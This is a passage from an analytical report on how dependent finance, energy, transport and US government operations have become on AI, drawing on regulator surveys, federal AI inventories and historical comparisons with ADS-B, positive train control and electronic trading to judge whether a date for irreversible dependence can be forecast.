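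That verdict depends on whom the regulators counted. The 2024 figure covered only firms that used AI. If the "almost half" in 2026 includes the 14% of respondents that use none, the share among users is about 40%. In that case the forecast is on track, and firms did not overestimate their own speed.

Firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as high materiality in 2026, compared with 16% of use cases in 2024, but Wraight notes that the absolute number rated high materiality rose. The total number of systems must therefore have more than doubled in two years, since 7% of the new total exceeds 16% of the old one. Some of that growth came from having more respondents. If all 196 firms supplied counts, the average per firm rose to at least 1.4 times its 2024 level. If only the 105 full responses did, it rose to at least 2.6 times that level.

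The average number of systems per firm is rising even though many firms have ten or fewer, which suggests that the gap between the largest users and the rest is widening. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems reported in 2026. Forecasts based on the median firm will miss most of what happens at those ten, which probably matter more for financial stability.

### Adoption rates from other surveys

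Other organisations have produced quite different adoption rates for the same industry in the same year. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’* reports that the software supplier Finastra found that 99% of financial firms in Britain use AI. Finastra concluded that the debate over adoption was coming to an end. The regulators' figure of 86% would mean that about one firm in seven does not use AI.

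Both figures could be accurate for the people who answered. But Finastra chose the questions, and because it sells technology to financial institutions, it gains if bankers believe that all their competitors have already adopted AI. A sponsored survey like this can show that almost every executive who replied regards something at their firm as AI. It can also give a fair idea of where they say their budgets are going, which here includes security and cloud computing. However, executives may not know whether the payments team could get through a day without its AI system, and a rate of 99% can hardly rise further.

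Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed firms and regulators worldwide on whether they used AI and how far they had adopted it. It found that 81% of firms had adopted AI "at some level", but only 40% described themselves as being at one of the two advanced stages, "Scaling" and "Transforming", so about half of adopters were still at an earlier stage. Among regulators, 20% reported advanced adoption. The gap between firms and regulators may affect the speed of rule-making, the third input to a closing date, because officials who rarely use AI may take longer to see where firms have come to rely on it.

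Most of the uses were in back-office work such as software engineering and data management. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* describes a wide gap between early experiments and integration across whole institutions. At large institutions, 76% of respondents found it hard to measure AI's value, which is a reason to expect some projects to stall or end. Among the more mature adopters, however, 51% were piloting or deploying new financial products that run on AI.

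The Cambridge report also has a chapter called "AI in 2030". Judging by the summary in SME Finance Forum's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), its outlook rests at least partly on what respondents expect. They anticipate significant shifts in competition, some consolidation of the industry, and far more retraining of staff than outright job losses. Industry insiders' opinions are useful, but "significant shifts in competition" has no resolution criterion, so almost any outcome in 2030 could be said to fit. A prediction that the share of firms at the advanced stages will rise from 40% to, say, 70% by 2030 could be scored if Cambridge asked the same firms the same question again.

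Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their licensed local affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！*, a Chinese-language news report, gives the results. About 95% expected to speed up their deployment of AI over the next 12 months, but this forecast is hard to get wrong because no firm had to say by how much. A more useful finding is that 90% had connected AI tools to their internal systems, which is usually a precondition for stage two of embedding.

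The Hong Kong results also show how loosely firms use the word "agent". Only 30% of institutions there had deployed agents, and another 25% were running trials. Among British firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% said they had deployed them. The two surveys took place within weeks of each other. The gap probably arises because a coding assistant counts as an agent in one survey and as ordinary software in the other. It's hard to believe that British firms are so far ahead, particularly as the Hong Kong sample consisted of large institutions.

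### From use to dependence

Some of the British questions come closer to measuring dependence. In 2022, firms sorted their machine-learning applications into five stages, from experiments to applications critical to a business area, and put 14% in the critical category. The share was 42% at non-bank lenders and 12% at banks, while investment firms reported no critical applications. Among business areas, the share was highest in treasury (40%), credit (34%) and payments (31%). A financial firm can't suspend these functions for long, so the sector-wide average understates dependence where removing the applications would do the most harm.

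Firms also seemed to be moving through the early stages quickly. In 2019, 44% of applications had not yet reached deployment. By 2022 the share was only 10%, although the Bank of England notes that it had asked the question somewhat differently. In both years firms named old computer systems as a leading obstacle. By 2024 the biggest constraint outside regulation was whether the models were safe and robust enough, followed by a shortage of skilled people. If those answers are comparable, the integration lag in finance now depends less on old computer systems and more on firms' confidence in the models, so it could shorten or lengthen depending on how the models perform.

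The 2024 survey classified use cases by materiality instead of stage. Firms rated 62% of them as low, 22% as medium and 16% as high. So although 75% of firms had adopted AI, much of the AI in finance was still peripheral. Some of the high-materiality use cases, like some of the applications that firms called critical in 2022, may also have had a good fallback.

The share probably dropped to 7% in 2026 because firms added a great many minor tools. Respondents as a group did not become less dependent, since the absolute number of important systems rose. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), generative AI now accounts for 56% of systems, and in 2024 firms had rated 71% of their foundation-model use cases as low materiality.

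High-materiality systems are also more concentrated than AI use in general. The ten leading firms in 2026 reported 62% of them. If these are the same ten firms that reported 43% of all systems, about 10% of their systems are high-materiality, compared with about 5% at the other firms.

The clearest change is in who supplies the important systems. Outside suppliers provided 17% of applications in 2022, 33% of use cases in 2024 and 39% of systems in 2026. Their share of high-materiality systems rose from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026. In 2024, firms rated roughly one in six use cases as high-materiality, whether bought or built in-house. In 2026, they gave that rating to about 9.5% of bought systems and 5.4% of those built in-house. The total number of high-materiality systems also rose, so the number from outside suppliers must have grown by more than half.

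Whether a firm builds or buys its AI affects how hard it is to reverse adoption, which adoption rates don't measure. A bank that wrote its own fraud model employs people who can repair it or rebuild the previous version, while a bank that rents one may have nobody who understands how it works. Firms seem aware of this. 77% of respondents said they had deep technical knowledge of systems they developed themselves, but only 24% said so for third-party systems. For the third-party systems they considered highly material, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts.

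The largest suppliers are also becoming more dominant. The three model providers that firms named most often made up 18% of those named in 2022 and 44% in 2024. In 2026, the top three companies offering models over the internet accounted for 54% of the relationships that firms reported. The 2026 figure uses a different base, so the increase since 2024 may be smaller or larger than it looks. The top three cloud providers' share rose from 73% in 2024 to 79% in 2026. The Treasury has since brought four cloud providers under direct oversight of their resilience.

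In 2024, firms expected critical dependence on third parties to increase more than any other systemic risk over the following three years. They gave no figure, so their forecast can't be scored precisely, but the direction was right. Wraight reports that firms expect a further increase. In 2026, 40% of respondents rated these dependencies a high or severe concern, and 63% thought they would be one within one to three years.

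Autonomy has changed much less. In 2024, firms said that 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. In 2026, 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy, or about two of the 105 that responded in full. The two figures aren't comparable, since one is a share of use cases and the other a share of firms, but both suggest that financial firms rarely let modern AI act entirely alone, even though they long ago automated much of the routine work of trading with conventional software. DIGIT also reports that 46% of firms had agents that could act within preset rules, while no more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

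Regulators could therefore still require human approval for such actions while disrupting very few firms. Requiring a fallback could disrupt more of them, because an AI system that only advises can also become indispensable. Some participants at the Bank of England's (2026) roundtables in February thought that switching between AI providers might become harder as firms build models into agents that run through their core business processes.

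The most direct evidence on how hard adoption would be to reverse comes from firms' answers about leaving their suppliers. Lewis Silkin notes that firms in the 2026 survey classed many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, yet only a minority had tested an exit plan. A firm that has never tried to leave is guessing how hard it would be, and so is any regulator that relies on the firm's answer. A better question for the next survey would be how many high-materiality systems each firm has switched off for a full working day in the past year while keeping the service running.

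## Records of what energy, transport and government bodies have deployed

The British finance surveys rely on what firms tell their regulators about AI in general. In energy, transport and government, more of the evidence is about specific systems, because authorities have begun to require inventories and because suppliers and agencies announce what they install, so some deployments can be placed on the four stages of embedding. Most of those on record are at stage one or two. A few in the US government may have reached stage three, partly because staff left for reasons unrelated to AI.

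### New York's inventory of utility AI

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, ordered electric, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that they had 60 days to file, until about 16 November. They must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The companies must report again every six months, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), and the commission will use the results to decide what further regulation it needs.

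The inventory described in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) is closer to a census than an audit, because the companies describe their own systems. The commission raised its concern about growing dependency before it had the results, so that concern cannot rest on a count from the inventory. The regulators observed that AI was becoming part of day-to-day operations and worried about, among other things, its "functional brittleness". They did have examples of use. Utilities in the state use AI to predict outages and electricity use, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone images and decide where to manage vegetation. These examples show that utilities use AI in core operations, but not that they depend on it.

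The order's definition of AI will affect how many systems are reported. It covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Read literally, it includes both the grid operator's old statistical forecast and the AI forecast that replaced it. If one utility lists every such model and another lists only recent ones, the difference between their totals will mostly reflect how they interpreted the definition. The second round of reports, due around May 2027, should be more useful because it will allow comparisons over time for any company that keeps the same interpretation.

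Connecticut officials know even less about how widely utilities use AI. In October 2026 the state's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel petitioned the utility regulator for a review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Tong wants the review because his office knows that utilities use AI, but the extent is not public. The petition covers metering, power-plant maintenance, outside vendors and how closely people oversee each system. Regulators can evidently speed up adoption as well as slow it down. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) announces a study of how to integrate AI into the daily operation of plants and distribution systems to improve efficiency and reliability.

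It is too late to require approval before use for the AI systems that utilities in New York and Connecticut already run. The public record does not show when that option closed, which makes it harder to forecast when it will close elsewhere.

### Forecasting, planning and control on the grid

American utilities already use deep learning to forecast load and weather, manage vegetation, and run demand response, in which customers cut their consumption at busy times. AI is probably most embedded in forecasting. Utility Dive describes a partnership between Google and Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, as a shift toward AI-driven forecasting. The utility is at stage two if the AI forecast feeds directly into the schedule, and at stage three if it has also let its older method lapse.

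AI is newer in grid planning. GridCARE, a company whose software New York's regulators mention in their order, works with the utility National Grid to find spare capacity on the network. Before connecting a new data centre, a utility normally has to check whether the grid could serve it in the worst conditions, and may conclude that it must build new lines first. GridCARE's models search a huge number of operating scenarios for the rare hours when the network would run short, and the software then proposes ways to get through those hours, such as batteries. The company puts the usual wait for power at three to seven years and says its approach can reduce it to as little as six to twelve months, but these figures come from a seller describing a first project.

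GridCARE's tool advises planners, who could go back to slower studies, so by the usual test it is at stage one or early stage two. The consequences of its advice are harder to reverse. If planners connect a data centre because the software calculated that capacity would fall short for only 40 hours a year, and the utility later drops the software, the data centre will still be there. Operators will still have to manage those 40 hours on a grid with less slack. A regulator who considers only how hard it would be to switch off the AI will underestimate how hard it would be to reverse its effects.

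Of the cases on record, a British pilot from December 2025 comes closest to real-time control. National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026) reports that software from Emerald AI, a start-up backed by National Grid's venture capital arm, cut a data centre's energy use by more than a third in under a minute during simulated strain on the grid. The AI took action itself, but this was a trial under simulated conditions, so it is still stage one. It would become stage two if grid operators began to rely on such cuts and held fewer power stations in reserve.

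Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities have not deployed AI more widely partly because its outputs are uneven and cannot be audited. One expert said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". A utility that cannot explain a blackout to its regulator has good reason to keep AI in an advisory role. That reason could disappear quickly if vendors supplied better logs. A rule requiring logs would therefore make AI both easier to govern and easier for utilities to adopt.

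Utilities have also become slower at moving projects from pilot to full rollout. In National Grid Partners' survey of innovation leaders at American utilities, 84% said this takes their organisation more than a year, up from 78% in 2025 and 66% in 2024. Respondents blamed a shortage of workers skilled in AI and the industry's cautious culture. Lack of money is not an obvious explanation, as 72% reported larger innovation budgets.

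The question covers innovation projects in general, and utilities may be attempting harder ones than before, but the answers are still evidence against the assumption that the integration lag shrinks as AI improves. In the same survey, 78% said they were deploying or operationalising at least one AI application to manage requests for grid connections. National Grid Partners invests in AI start-ups and benefits if adoption looks universal, so its finding about delays is more credible than its adoption figure.

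### Autonomy and dependence in transport

Robotaxis are the most autonomous AI in public use on the roads, and among the easiest for a city to do without. Companies such as Waymo carry passengers in some American cities without a driver. If a city suspended the service, people would take buses, drive themselves or call a taxi with a human driver, because robotaxis still make up a small share of all trips. Robotaxis are therefore at stage one for the city's transport system, despite being fully automated, but at stage four for the company that runs them, because it has no drivers to fall back on.

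Counts of robotaxi trips therefore measure the technology's success better than a city's dependence on it. Dependence would grow if human taxi drivers left the trade, or if a transit agency cut night buses because robotaxis covered the same routes. A city that wants to keep its options open should probably track the number of working taxi drivers as closely as the number of driverless cars.

Driverless metro trains have run since the early 1980s, using signalling software that follows fixed rules and involves no machine learning. The cities that run them depend on conventional automation, which engineers can test against a specification. Counting these trains as AI would wrongly suggest that some cities became dependent on AI decades ago. The history is still relevant because it shows that passengers and regulators will accept a railway with no drivers to take over.

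In aviation, the widest reported use is in airlines' own planning. Air Space Intelligence (2026), a Boston company, says its AI platform "already manages over 40% of all US air traffic at major airlines", and names Alaska, Delta and United. "Manages" must mean helping airlines plan flights, because controllers at the Federal Aviation Administration keep aircraft apart and can refuse a planned route. The 40% is the vendor's own figure, and it is unclear whether it is a share of all US flights or only of the major airlines' flights.

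If the claim is even roughly right, this software probably affects more passengers than all the robotaxis in the country. It may also be at stage two, because an airline that plans thousands of flights with one tool has likely organised its operations centre around it. American rules require a licensed dispatcher to share responsibility with the captain for each scheduled airline flight, so airlines have to keep employing people qualified to plan flights. That is close to a mandatory fallback, although it can't guarantee that dispatchers stay practised at planning without the software.

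Air Space Intelligence is now moving into electricity. In May 2026 it announced a project to give National Grid's planners and operators recommendations on outages, extreme weather and where to connect small power sources. A Massachusetts programme with a special focus on demonstration projects is helping to pay for it, which suggests the project is at stage one. A sector-by-sector inventory would not show that the same supplier works in both aviation and electricity. If airlines and power companies both came to use recommendations from one supplier's models, a single fault could affect both, and neither sector's regulator would see the whole exposure.

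### Counting the US government's uses

Governments publish the most detailed records. Since the end of the first Trump administration, US civilian agencies have had to publish inventories of their AI use cases. The early ones were poor. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the inventories of 23 agencies and recommended that 15 of them add missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance. Later inventories are better, but their totals still need careful reading.

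| Inventory | Use cases | Agencies reporting uses | Flagged as higher-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 21 | No comparable figure |
| 2024 | 1,757 at first, later 2,133 | 37, later 41 | 351 (16.5% of the later total) |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 | 445 (12.3%) |

The number of AI use cases reported by federal agencies rose fivefold in two years, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Growth rates for the most recent year differ because the 2024 inventory had two totals. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) uses the earlier total and reports growth of 105%, while Brookings uses the later one and reports 69%.

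Much of the 69% increase also comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 use cases to 425 after it started to include research and development projects. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that, according to a NASA spokeswoman, neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use had changed much. Excluding NASA, the government's total grew by 51%. The Department of Energy reported 340 uses, up 330%, and its earlier totals had also fluctuated as its understanding of which research to count changed. Excluding both agencies, the government's total grew by about 40%.

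The growth from 2023 to 2024 needs a similar correction. The full inventory tripled, but at a fixed group of 11 agencies GAO counted a rise from 571 to 1,110 use cases, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agency AI use doubled in 2024, GAO finds* (2025). A good part of the tripling must have come from agencies outside that group, many of which had reported little or nothing before.

*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most basic and applied research from reporting. The military uses of AI behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for instance, would never appear. OMB also lets agencies report 20 common types of use collectively, including drafting documents, generating code and managing cybersecurity. A department can therefore use AI for security monitoring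 without adding an entry to the 3,611, unless it judges the use to be high-impact.

But the total includes projects that nobody relies on yet. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of OMB's data, found 1,040 uses deployed, 440 in pilots, 1,479 still in development or acquisition, and 314 retired. The remaining 338 had no usable stage label. So between 29% and 38% of the uses were in service, depending on how many of the unlabelled ones were deployed.

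The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lists many more AI uses than it has in service. Its list grew 62%, from 227 uses in 2024 to 367 in 2025. Its active uses grew 6%, from 130 to 138, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). MeriTalk reports that 136 of the other entries were in development or acquisition, 21 were in pilots and 72 had been retired.

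Those 72 retirements amount to almost a third of the 2024 list. They show that a large share of AI projects end before they become embedded, which a forecast leaves out if it counts every new project as a step towards dependence. Some of the retired projects may never have got beyond development, so the figure doesn't prove that the VA can easily remove a system in daily use.

### High-impact uses and what agencies say about them

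The number of important uses is a better measure of dependence than the total. Their share appears to have fallen from 16.5% to 12.3% between 2024 and 2025, but the definition also changed. In 2024 agencies had to flag any use that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025 they had to flag a use as high-impact only if the AI was the "principal basis" for the outcome. An AI forecast that a duty manager signs off every morning would clearly meet the 2024 definition but might not meet the 2025 one.

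Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories. Agencies had flagged 207 of these in 2024, of which 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Another eight gained one. The new definition therefore reduced the number flagged in this group by about 12%, to 183. If it had the same effect on the whole inventory, about 500 uses would have met the old definition in 2025, and the number of important uses would have grown by 43% since 2024 instead of the reported 27%. Their share of all uses would still have fallen, to about 14%. This correction is rough because the uses that could be matched by name may not be typical.

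Agencies have some freedom to decide whether a system counts as high-impact. They examined another 110 uses that were presumed high-impact and decided they were not. The Department of Health and Human Services reported two high-impact uses out of 447, while the VA reported 215 out of 367. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it can be really hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, and easier to tell whether it is part of the process.

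Agencies had until April 2026 to bring their high-impact uses into line with minimum safeguards or stop using them. Around that time, some agencies added detail to their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label. The rule applied to systems already in service, which is evidence that requiring design changes and removing systems were both still options in 2026, at least on paper. Enforcement is less certain, as Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

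One required answer comes fairly close to measuring fallback. OMB asks whether each deployed high-impact use has a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. AI Analytics found that, of the 445 high-impact uses, agencies reported an established fail-safe for 37 and one in progress for 81. They said the question did not apply to 10 and gave no answer for 317. Some of the blanks are legitimate, because the requirement covers only fully deployed systems. Even among the 128 uses with an answer, only 29% had a fail-safe in place. A fail-safe might also only stop the system, which protects people from a faulty decision but doesn't provide another way to pay their benefits.

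Waivers may be a much better indicator of agencies' dependence on AI than the number of use cases. An agency's chief AI officer can excuse a system from a safeguard if compliance would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", among other grounds. An official who signs a waiver for that reason states in writing that the agency cannot easily do without the system as it stands. OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of every waiver with its justification, so researchers could count the waivers granted on this ground each year.

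### Where the government would miss AI most

Among civilian agencies, AI is most deeply embedded in claims processing. FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) reports that the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, processes four to five million claims a day with about 500 fraud investigators. The agency runs about 250 AI models daily to flag suspicious bills. If the models stopped, each investigator would have to screen 8,000 to 10,000 claims a day, or one about every three seconds of an eight-hour day, so people could not take over the work.

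Whether that makes it stage four depends on the function. Without the models, the agency could not examine every claim for fraud as it does now. It could still pay doctors and hospitals, but it would pay more bills that it ought to question. Officials credit the team that investigates the riskiest cases with saving nearly $2 billion in its first year, though lawyers and investigators contributed to this as well as AI. Switching off the models would therefore probably cost a large amount each year, but less than $2 billion. Stage two seems right for paying claims, which is the critical function.

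The VA's claims system is a stronger candidate for stage three. Its Automated Decision Support software helped to cut the average time to process a veteran's claim from 141 days to 81. If the department switched the software off and went back to 141 days while receiving and completing claims at the same rate, the number of pending claims would eventually rise by about 74%. Veterans would still get decisions, but the department would need either many more staff or politicians willing to tolerate the delays. Accuracy is one reason to want changes to the process. The department reported accuracy of 94% for individual issues but 83% for whole claims, and a veterans' leader told Congress that quality should come before speed.

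More than 95,000 VA employees also use the department's chatbot, and they report that it saves them two to three hours a week. If that is accurate, the savings equal about 4,700 to 7,100 full-time jobs. While those employees remain, removing the chatbot would slow their work. If the department cut staff in line with the hours saved, it would have to rehire thousands of people to do the same work without the chatbot. Those cuts would move the VA from stage two to stage three even if the chatbot became no more capable.

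Staff cuts can reduce fallback capacity even when AI is not the reason for them. The Internal Revenue Service, which uses AI to help choose which tax returns to audit, lost 63 employees who worked on AI to staff cuts. This may slow the introduction of new systems, and it leaves fewer people who could repair, replace or safely withdraw the existing ones. Forecasts that treat the loss of fallback capacity as a by-product of adoption will miss cases in which a budget decision causes it in a single year.

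Government agencies, like financial firms, rely on outside suppliers. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies gave details. For projects not yet deployed, in-house teams and contractors had roughly equal shares. Brookings suggests that agencies may be able to build prototypes but need vendors to put them into service. Another possibility is that newer projects rely more on internal staff. If the first explanation is right, today's pilots will become harder to reverse as they enter service.

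### Whether the records support a date for dependence

The table compares the deepest recorded use of AI in each sector. The stages are judgements, because no operator has published a test of running a function with its AI switched off. The finance row uses the British surveys.

| Sector | Deepest use found | Likely stage | Growth between two dates | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
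| Energy | AI forecasts of electricity demand | Two | Utilities needing over a year from pilot to rollout: 66% in 2024, 84% in 2026 | How many utilities still maintain a second forecast |
| Transport | Flight planning at major airlines | Two | None: the vendor gives a single figure | How well dispatchers plan without the software |
| US government | Processing of veterans' claims | Two, perhaps three | Active AI uses at the VA: 130 in 2024, 138 in 2025 | Defence and intelligence; staff needed to work without AI |
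| Finance | Systems that firms rate as highly material | Two, perhaps three | British firms using AI: 75% in 2024, 86% in 2026 | Whether firms can run the service with the system off |

None of these records can be used to estimate when infrastructure will become dependent on AI. That would require at least two measurements of dependence taken at different times, but the growth figures measure adoption, active projects or delay. The energy figure suggests slower embedding.

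The VA's record also shows the risk of extrapolating from a short series. Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) reports that an official told Congress in January 2024 that 40 of the department's AI uses were operational, and that the 2024 inventory listed 130. If that growth rate had continued for another year, the next inventory would have shown about 420 active uses, but it showed 138. Part of the earlier jump may have come from a change in what officials counted as operational, but a forecaster could not have known that at the time.

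Given utilities' past delays, a typical utility that begins piloting an AI system in late 2026 will probably not have fully rolled it out before late 2027. It would then still have to pass through stages two and three, so reaching stage four before 2029 would require unusually fast reorganisation or a sudden loss of staff. This limit does not apply to systems already in service, such as demand forecasts, because their rollout delay has already passed.

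## What earlier infrastructure technologies suggest about speed

Records of AI in infrastructure go back only a few years, so analysts often use older technologies to estimate how long embedding takes. Some fit the curve that earlier technologies followed to early figures for AI. Others compare AI with particular systems that railways, airlines or power companies had to install. Curve fitting can easily produce an estimate of three to seven years. The comparisons with particular systems mostly suggest longer periods, although electronic trading shows that the last stage can be quick.

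### The diffusion curve

Economists have fitted S-shaped curves to the spread of technology since 1957, when Zvi Griliches studied the share of American corn acreage planted with hybrid seed. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, give the usual formula, the logistic curve. In slightly different notation it is:

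y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here y(t) is the share of operators using the technology at time t, L is the ceiling that the share approaches, k is the speed, and t₀ is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling.

One explanation for the shape is that operators learn from each other. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, fastest in the middle, and slow again at the end because few non-users remain. Another explanation is that operators differ in size, skills and costs, and each adopts the technology when it becomes worthwhile for them. If the second explanation is right, early adopters are the operators for whom adoption was easiest, so their pace is a poor guide to how fast the rest will adopt.

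When the ceiling is 100%, the odds of use (the share of users divided by the share of non-users) grow by the same factor, e^k, every year. As use rises from 10% to 90% of operators, the odds rise from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase that takes (ln 81)/k years, or about 4.4/k.

### Three to seven years from two data points

Suppose that 5% of grid operators cannot schedule a day's generation without AI, and that two years later the share is 15%. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured dependence twice. The odds have risen by a factor of 3.35 in two years, so k is about 0.60 a year. If the curve holds, half of operators will depend on AI 2.9 years after the second reading, and 90% will after 6.5 years. An analyst who thinks the option to remove AI closes somewhere between those two points could report a window of three to seven years.

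Small changes to the inputs move the dates by years:

| Second reading | Ceiling | k per year | Years until 50% depend on AI | Years until 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 0.60 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| 12% | 100% | 0.48 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| 18% | 100% | 0.71 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 60% | 0.65 | 4.2 | Never |

In a survey of 100 operators, the difference between 15% and 12% is three operators, and sampling error can be larger than that. With a random sample of 118, the number of firms that answered the Bank of England's 2024 survey, a reading of 15% could mean a true share anywhere from 8.6% to 21.4%. Even if the first reading were exact, the date when half of operators depend on AI could then be anywhere from 1.6 to 8.1 years away.

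Uncertainty about the ceiling is a worse problem, because surveying more respondents would not reduce it. Ceilings of 60% and 100% both fit the two readings perfectly, and distinguishing them requires later readings. Regulators could also change the ceiling. If they required every large operator to keep a working fallback, dependence might level off well below 100% while adoption continued to rise.

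### Aircraft position broadcasting

The American programme to make aircraft broadcast their positions is a real test of this kind of extrapolation. The system, called ADS-B, has an "Out" function that works out an aircraft's position by satellite and transmits it to controllers, and an "In" function that lets pilots see the aircraft around them.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a network of ADS-B ground stations in 2007. Its final rule (Federal Register, 2010) gave aircraft owners until 1 January 2020 to install ADS-B Out. The trade publication AIN (2010) reported that the FAA expected to complete the ground stations in 2013. The FAA declared them complete in April 2014, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Greater Adherence to ADS-B Contract Terms May Generate Better Performance* (2017).

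The auditors found that about 0.2% of aircraft had compliant equipment in 2012 and slightly more than 5% by 2014. A logistic curve through those two points reaches half of aircraft around 2016 and 90% around 2017. By November 2016, however, only about 11% of US commercial aircraft had the equipment. A new curve through the 5% and 11% points reaches half no earlier than 2021 and 90% no earlier than 2026.

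That was wrong in the other direction. The FAA's *ADS-B Progress Report* (2019) shows that large airlines reached 72% in April 2019 and 95% by the start of November. The 2014 and 2016 figures cover different fleets, which may explain part of the second error, but the main reason is surely the deadline. Airlines gained little by installing the equipment early, so most waited until the deadline was near. Between April and November 2019, k for the large airlines was about 3.4 a year, nearly six times the rate in the invented example. A logistic curve assumes that k stays constant, but a regulator can change k by setting a deadline.

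Other owners were slower. Only 48% of piston-engined private aircraft had complied by November 2019, although many of them rarely fly where the rule applies. The business aviation association NBAA (2020) reported in June that owners had equipped another 21,175 aircraft since the deadline. The FAA thought full compliance was possible by January 2023. An exemption for some airlines' positioning equipment also ran until the end of 2024, according to a report by PARC, an aviation advisory committee.

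Controllers did not depend completely on ADS-B, even where nearly every airliner was equipped with it. The FAA told congressional staff that controllers could still use ground radar to handle an aircraft without ADS-B safely and efficiently.

ADS-B In took a very different course because nobody required it. It had no timetable in 2019, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Progress Seen as ADS-B Deadline Looms* (2019). The National Transportation Safety Board had repeatedly called for aircraft to both send and receive positions over two decades, according to Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in AVweb's *Moran, Cruz Urge House Action on ROTOR Act*. The Senate's bill would set a deadline at the end of 2031. AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* reports that congressional leaders agreed in principle to require it in November 2026, nearly two years after a collision over Washington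 killed 67 people.

### Automatic braking on American railways

Positive train control slows or stops a train if the driver misses a red signal or goes too fast. Accident investigators had recommended it since 1969, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015). Congress required it in October 2008, a month after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and gave the railways until the end of 2015 to install it.

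GAO interviewed 29 railways a few months before that deadline. Twenty expected to finish one to five years late, and three could not name a date. Congress then postponed the deadline to the end of 2018 and let the U.S. Department of Transportation give railways that met certain conditions up to two more years. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that the system was operating on all 57,536 required miles. The railways took twelve years instead of the seven Congress had planned, even with about $3.4 billion in federal grants and loans and a requirement that had shrunk from about 68,000 miles in 2015.

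Much of the delay came from making the parts work together. Railways had to combine more than 20 major components, many of them first-generation products from a few vendors. They also run trains on each other's tracks, so a railway could equip its whole network and still be unable to operate the system fully. One large freight company had to decide whether each of 260 other railways using its tracks needed the equipment. According to U.S. Department of Transportation guidance, the last extension was only for operational work, not hardware, which suggests that testing and coordination took longer than installation.

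AI in air traffic control or a national payments system would face similar coordination problems. A single utility can change how it forecasts demand without asking its neighbours, so it would avoid them. The railways' experience is therefore a better guide to AI in shared systems than to AI that one operator can introduce alone.

### Smart meters and electronic trading

Smart meters automatically send a home's energy use to its supplier. The British government originally wanted them in homes and small businesses across Great Britain by the end of 2020, and made energy suppliers responsible for installing them. Fewer than half of meters were smart by that date, and about two-thirds were four years later. Households could refuse a smart meter, and many early models lost their smart functions when customers changed supplier. Several million meters therefore counted as installed even though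 someone still had to read them by hand.

Financial markets moved to electronic trading mainly because exchanges competed for business. Nasdaq began displaying prices on screens in 1971, yet the New York Stock Exchange still relied on its trading floor more than thirty years later. Its share of trading in the stocks it listed then fell quickly, from almost 80% in early 2005 to about 25% by late 2009, with most of the rest going to faster electronic markets. New rules helped by protecting prices that traders could reach automatically and leaving slower manual prices unprotected.

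Trading in German government bond futures moved even faster. In early 1997 most of it took place on the floor of a London exchange, LIFFE. By the end of 1998 almost all of it had moved to an electronic exchange in Frankfurt. Traders want to be where other traders are, so once enough of them had left, the others had little choice but to follow. LIFFE soon closed its floor.

Algorithmic trading, in which software decides when and how to trade, then spread through the electronic markets. By 2010, high-frequency firms, which trade automatically at very high speed, accounted for roughly half of the trading volume in American shares. Electronic markets already existed, so these firms did not have to wait for them to be built.

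| Technology | What drove it | Planned date | What happened | The older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive train control, United States | A 2008 law | End of 2015 | Complete in December 2020 | Crews still drive the trains |
| ADS-B Out, United States | A 2010 rule | Ground stations in 2013, aircraft by January 2020 | Stations in April 2014; most airliners on time, many small aircraft late | Radar still worked at the deadline |
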